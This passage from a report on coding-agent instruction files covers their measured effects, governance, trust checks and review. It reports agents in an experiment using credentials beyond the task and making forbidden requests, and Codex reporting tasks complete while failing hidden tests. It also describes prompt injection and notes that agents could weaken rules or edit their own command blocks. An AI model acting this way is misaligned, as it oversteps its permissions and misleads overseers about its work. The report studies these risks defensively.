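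Those nearly equal shares are about what we would expect if the files had no average effect. A project needed only five pull requests before and five after to qualify, and going from three merged to four out of five already counts as a 33% rise. Some individual changes are large (AutoGPT went from 43% to 65%, and Microsoft's adx-mon from 75% to 35%), but without a comparison group we can't tell what would have happened without the files. Agents and models also changed over the same months. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports rising merge rates for Claude and Copilot and falling ones for Cursor and Codex, though most of these trends were not statistically significant.

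Projects whose merge rate rose had longer files and more headings than those whose rate fell, with a median length of 976 words against 569 (p = 0.0029). Arabat and Sayagh therefore recommend more elaborate files. The evidence does not fully support this advice, since a team with time to write a long, orderly file probably also has time to describe tasks properly and check the results. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment across 1,650 sessions in which a file's length had no significant effect on how well agents followed instructions.

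Merging is a doubtful measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that the best predictor of a merge was what had happened to earlier agent pull requests in the same repository. Including tests or measurements with the fix made no detectable difference. In the data used in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026), 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, too fast for much review.

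Russo also found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests stay open lies between repositories, after accounting for the agent, the change and visible features of the project. Also accounting for whether a repository had an instruction file or a stated policy on agents changed the differences between repositories by less than 2.5%. This suggests that merely having a file explains little of those differences, though it doesn't measure the effect of adding one.

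### Benefits that tests would miss

In the controlled experiments, instruction files barely changed the share of tasks that passed their tests, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files raised costs. A file could still be worth having if it has other benefits.

Following conventions is the best-supported candidate. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that much of the revision to agents' pull requests was due to a mismatch with the team's expectations rather than broken code. Many of those pull requests would have passed a benchmark's tests. Cai and colleagues followed 160 rule changes and had a model judge up to five commits before and after each. Compliance with the new or revised rule rose from 49.1% to 72.1%. Part of that rise must come from developers changing the convention and the rule together, since code written before a rule existed had no reason to follow it. But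 in Xu and Wu's experiment, adding one sentence reversed most of the agents' choices, which shows that written instructions can cause this kind of effect.

Instruction files have not so far been shown to reduce review work. Among 99 projects with enough merged pull requests, Arabat and Sayagh found that discussion grew significantly in 15 after the first instruction file was added and shrank in 8. Merging became slower in 13 and faster in 8. Longer discussion isn't always bad, because a team may let agents try harder tasks once it has written instructions for them. In 10 projects, the merged changes did get significantly larger.

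A benchmark that starts every task from a fresh copy of the code can't measure complexity that builds up over months. To find out whether instruction files slow this buildup, researchers would have to add them to a random subset of projects before those projects start using agents, then track complexity over the following months.

Instruction files may also benefit the people who write and read them. A developer quoted by InfoQ (2026) kept a CLAUDE.md for about three months in two projects and thought that writing the file was more valuable than the agent's use of it. The developer had to explain odd, undocumented patterns in the code, and new colleagues could then read the explanations too.

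## Who controls the files and their changes

Control over these files involves four separate powers: defining the format, writing a file, approving changes to it, and deciding whether an agent loads and follows it. For example, if an agent finds a flaw in the JavaScript library's release procedure and proposes a correction, a maintainer can reject the edit. Even if the maintainer accepts it, a colleague's harness may not load the file, and the model may not follow it. The table shows who usually holds each power.

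| Holder | Format | Writing | Approval | Loading and obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Maintains the specification | – | Changes to the specification only | – |
| Harness vendor | Adds its own settings | Built-in skills | Changes to built-in skills | Writes the code that loads the files |
| Employer | – | Company-wide instructions | Can require a review | Can install instructions and skills centrally |
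| Repository maintainer | – | The project's files | Merges or rejects edits | Can commit settings with the project |
| User | – | Personal files and proposed edits | An agent's edits on the user's machine | Chooses the harness, trusted folders and skills |
| Skill publisher | – | The published skill | New versions of it | Writes the description that agents select by |
| Agent | – | Any file it has permission to edit | Only if someone lets it merge | Opens skills and follows instructions, or doesn't |

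### Who governs the formats

OpenAI gave AGENTS.md to the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025, the day it founded the organisation with Anthropic and Block. OpenAI (2025) said the move would ensure that no single company controls the format's direction. The foundation is a directed fund (a budget set aside for one purpose) within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the Linux kernel.

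The companies that use the format still have a lot of influence over it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) started with eight top-tier members, most of which sell AI models, agents or the cloud services that run them. By February 2026 it had 146 members and a governing board chair from Amazon's cloud business, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). Shared governance protects the format from the decisions of any one company, but not from interests that the whole industry shares.

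Agent Skills took longer to reach the foundation, although Willison had guessed in December 2025 that it would end up there. Anthropic had published the specification under an open licence, which lets anyone use it, but kept the power to change it. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), an article from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), reported in August that people proposed changes in a GitHub discussion thread and that the project had no technical charter or release schedule.

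The Agentic AI Foundation has governed the Agent Skills specification since 22 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the company handed over the name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the specification as individuals, and people can contribute without joining the foundation. Angie Jones, the foundation's vice-president, says a steering committee drawn from several companies guides the project. Anthropic keeps some influence because David Soria Parra, one of the two lead maintainers, works there. The company has proposed starting with a plan for numbered releases, a formal process for changes, and security advice for people who write or install skills.

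Both formats now belong to a group of ten projects at the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), but the foundation can't make a vendor support either one. Anthropic helped found it in December 2025, but Claude Code took another nine months to read AGENTS.md directly. The foundation also doesn't control what teams write in their files.

### Who decides what an agent loads

The vendor has the most direct power because it writes the harness. An employer can add its own instructions. Barbaste and colleagues found separate levels in Claude Code's code for managed, personal and project instructions, and the organisation supplies the managed ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that organisations on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans have also been able to manage skills from one place since December 2025.

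A managed instruction reaches every employee's agent without a commit to each repository. But Claude Code combines it with the personal and project files, so the model may still follow a line in one of them that contradicts it. An employer that has to prevent an action needs to enforce the ban in software.

Users can remove text as well as add it. In Claude Code, they can switch off all the built-in skills, or hide a single skill in the settings. Anthropic also documents a `/doctor` command that looks for unused skills and for CLAUDE.md text that the agent could work out from the code. It reports its findings and changes nothing until the user confirms.

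#### Folder trust and scanning

When a developer downloads a stranger's repository and starts an agent in it, the agent may load the stranger's instructions. Some harnesses therefore prompt the developer to indicate whether they trust the folder. Barbaste and colleagues found two versions of this check in the July code. In Gemini CLI, the answer determines which instruction files the harness looks for. Pi loads a project's skills, extensions and prompts only from trusted folders, but it loads instruction files such as AGENTS.md either way. According to Pi's documentation, the trust check is not a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach), and Pi can't protect against malicious text in those files.

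Pi records trust by folder path rather than by file contents, so if an update changes a skill in a trusted folder, the earlier approval apparently still covers it.

Hermes scans every instruction file for patterns typical of prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent act against its user's wishes, and blocks the whole file if it finds one. It also scans new skills and its own memory entries. OpenHands takes a milder approach and marks repository text as untrusted before the model reads it.

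Pattern matching can miss an attack that is worded in an unfamiliar way, and it can block a harmless security guide that quotes an attack. It also can't detect an instruction that is merely wrong. An outdated test command would pass both the trust check and the scan.

### From an agent's lesson to a shared file

Suppose the publishing job failed because the agent pushed the version tag before the project's automatic checks finished. The agent now plans to correct step 5 of `release-library`.

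The harness determines whether the agent may write to the file. Gemini CLI asks the user before each edit by default, but has another mode that approves edits automatically. OpenCode allows edits inside the project by default. In Codex, the sandbox keeps the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only even when the agent can write to the rest of the project. Codex looks for skills in `.agents/skills`, so the agent can't change the `release-library` skill from inside the sandbox. The root AGENTS.md is outside those folders, so it is easier to edit than a skill, even though it loads in every session and a skill loads only occasionally.

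If the agent may write, its edit produces a visible difference, or diff:

```
-5. Commit, tag the commit `vX.Y.Z`, and push both.
+5. Commit and push. Once the checks pass, tag the commit
+   `vX.Y.Z` and push the tag.
```

A reviewer can read this in seconds, but the diff doesn't show whether the lesson is true. The checks may have been slow only that day, or fixing the publishing job may make the new step unnecessary. A good proposal would include the error message and a successful trial release. GitHub can also require approval from a named owner of the file before anyone merges the change.

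Review of changes to instruction files may be less independent than it looks, because the person who approves an edit may be the one whose agent wrote it. Agents sign about a quarter of the commits that change these files, and many of the files have only one recorded author.

After the merge, colleagues get the new step when they next update their copy of the repository. A library of skills shared across many projects needs its own process for handling changes. The Fedora Project, which makes a version of Linux, asks contributors to submit a merge request for each new or improved skill. Jones gives two company examples. When a code review at BetterFutureLabs catches a recurring problem that the review skill missed, the team updates the skill and distributes it. At Brainlabs, staff in any job can submit a skill through Notion, a note-taking program, and a person reviews it before it reaches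 their agents. That lets someone who knows the work but not Git contribute a procedure. Jones's examples are success stories from an organisation that promotes the format, and they don't include error rates or review times.

If step 5 is wrong, a maintainer can restore the old text by reverting the commit. Reverting doesn't affect copies in other repositories or Codex sessions that are already running, and it doesn't withdraw a faulty release. Maintainers therefore need a record of where people have copied a shared file, as well as its edit history.

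### Private memory and updates from strangers

The agent could skip all of these steps by saving the same lesson in private memory. Codex has the most automatic system that Barbaste and colleagues found. A background process extracts lessons from recent sessions and removes secrets such as passwords. A second agent, with no network access, then merges the lessons into a folder on the user's machine. Nobody approves the result before Codex puts it into later sessions.

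One of Gemini CLI's agents searches finished sessions for possible skills and puts proposed edits in an inbox, where the user accepts or rejects them. No other system in the study has such an inbox. Hermes instead limits the damage by capping general notes at 2,200 characters and notes about the user at 1,375.

A mistake in private memory mostly affects one person, but it can be harder to notice because no colleague sees the diff. In OpenHands, a private note can also become an instruction for the whole team, because the model is told to save lasting facts in AGENTS.md and a developer may commit that file along with a code change.

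The publisher of a third-party skill writes and approves each update, and the user decides only whether to install it. People the user has never met may have reviewed the update carefully. GW OSPO points out that people usually install a skill because they know less about the subject than its author, which also makes its mistakes hard for them to spot.

One defence is to pin the version, so that the skill changes only when the user chooses. Agent Skills describes skills as version-controlled folders, but none of the six fields in the specification pins a version, and a version number under `metadata` is only a label. A team can instead pin a skill by committing a copy to its own repository and treating every update as a proposed edit.

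A copied file does not receive corrections until someone imports them. GW OSPO gives the example of a skill that prepares research budgets at Syracuse University, using pay limits and overhead rates that expire. If nobody updates it, the skill will keep producing neat spreadsheets based on last year's rules. The article recommends that publishers name a maintainer and set a review schedule from the start.

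Users can also fork a skill and develop their own version. A scientific-writing skill described in the article has more than a hundred forks. One adds advice for physicists and a file that records what changed and why. That record would help a later maintainer decide which updates from the original still make sense.

Reviewers of an update need to read its frontmatter as well as its steps. If the new version adds a tool to the experimental `allowed-tools` field, the user no longer sees a permission prompt for that tool. The field only grants permissions, so leaving a tool out doesn't forbid it. Huang and colleagues found that even updates meant to make public skills safer reduced serious scanner warnings in at most about 15% of cases.

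### Written rules and enforced permissions

An instruction file can contain a request that an agent not do something, while an enforced permission makes the action fail. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare the two and published the plan before running the experiment. The test used Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, all with permission prompts turned off.

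Each agent worked on small programming projects under three conditions: no instruction file, a 278-word file of rules, or a neutral file of similar length. Hidden tests checked the code. In separate tasks, three of the agents faced four boundaries that Dhuri built, such as a service that refused a request and a destructive action that the task didn't need. For these tasks, the rules file had an extra rule about the boundary being tested.

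Three of the boundaries involved requests to a stand-in service. For them, Dhuri also built a gate, an ordinary program that blocked a fixed list of requests and recorded each attempt. The table covers these three boundaries, with 45 runs per condition.

| Condition | Gate | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs that crossed the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | On | 3 | 0 |
| Rules file | On | 2 | 0 |
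| Neutral file | Off | 7 | 3 |

The gate stopped every forbidden request, all of which came from OpenCode. The difference between three runs and two is not useful evidence about the written rule. An error in Dhuri's script prevented any runs at these boundaries with the rules file and the gate off, so the study can't show how often agents would have crossed with only a written rule to stop them. The fourth boundary had no gate, but no agent crossed it with the rules file or with no file.

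One smaller result suggests that the rule had some effect. OpenCode used a credential that wasn't meant for the task in all five relevant runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With a written rule against this, it tried to do so in one of five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove the effect, and this was one of many secondary measures.

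#### The same rule, read two ways

The effect was much larger on the ordinary programming tasks, where Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file and 67.7% with the rules. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

Two lines in the file could conflict, which Dhuri hadn't planned. One required certain operations to check an idempotency key, a label that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. The other required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex added the check to operations where the task hadn't mentioned it, so the hidden tests failed because they never sent a key. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex passed its own tests and reported the work complete, although it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Those 11 steps come from only four projects, because later steps inherited the first mistake.

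Dhuri concludes that "the file acted as advice". That fits the different ways agents resolved the conflict, but it understates the file's effect on Codex, which followed one line so strictly that it broke the task. Xu and Wu's agents also mostly followed outdated files. Written rules clearly change what agents do. They make poor security controls because their effect depends on how each model interprets them, whereas a gate blocks the same request from every agent.

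Enforcement also has gaps. Dhuri's gate works only because someone could list the forbidden requests in advance. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's hook raised false alarms and missed a dangerous command. Dhuri's experiment also left out the permission prompts that many users rely on, so it doesn't show how well the prompts work.

For the JavaScript library, the rule against publishing by hand could stay in AGENTS.md so that agents know the reason for it. A Codex policy rule could enforce part of it:

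```
prefix_rule(
  pattern = ["pnpm", "publish"],
  decision = "forbidden",
  match = [["pnpm", "publish"]],
  not_match = [["pnpm", "test"]],
)
```

When Codex loads the policy, it checks the rule against the examples in the last two lines, which catches some mistakes. But the rule covers only commands that begin with those two words. The team would be safer if it gave the publishing credential only to the publishing job, so that neither an agent nor a developer could publish from a laptop.

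### Free editing or mandatory review

The best argument for letting agents edit these files freely is that reviews take someone's time and most lessons are small. If a correction waits a week for approval, agents will repeat the same mistake all week. Version control makes a bad edit easy to reverse, and the very quick merges in Russo's data suggest that a required review may be a formality.

Changes to a shared file warrant review because one wrong line can mislead every colleague's agent. Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes break working skills when they edit them. An agent may also weaken a rule without bad intent. For example, if "Stop on any failure" keeps it from finishing a release, it could record the lesson that some failures are safe to ignore.

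No experiment has compared teams that let agents edit freely with teams that review every change. For shared files, review still seems worth the effort, because most projects change these files rarely and a typical edit is short. Skipping review is reasonable for private notes if the user can read and delete them. A team whose agents propose many edits could collect them in an inbox like Gemini CLI's and review them together once a week.

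Hooks, permission rules and the settings that control them need stronger protection than either kind of note. If an agent can edit the program that blocks a command, the block works only as long as the agent leaves that program alone. Codex's read-only `.codex` folder helps prevent this for settings stored in the project, and a team can add a named reviewer for any change a person makes there.
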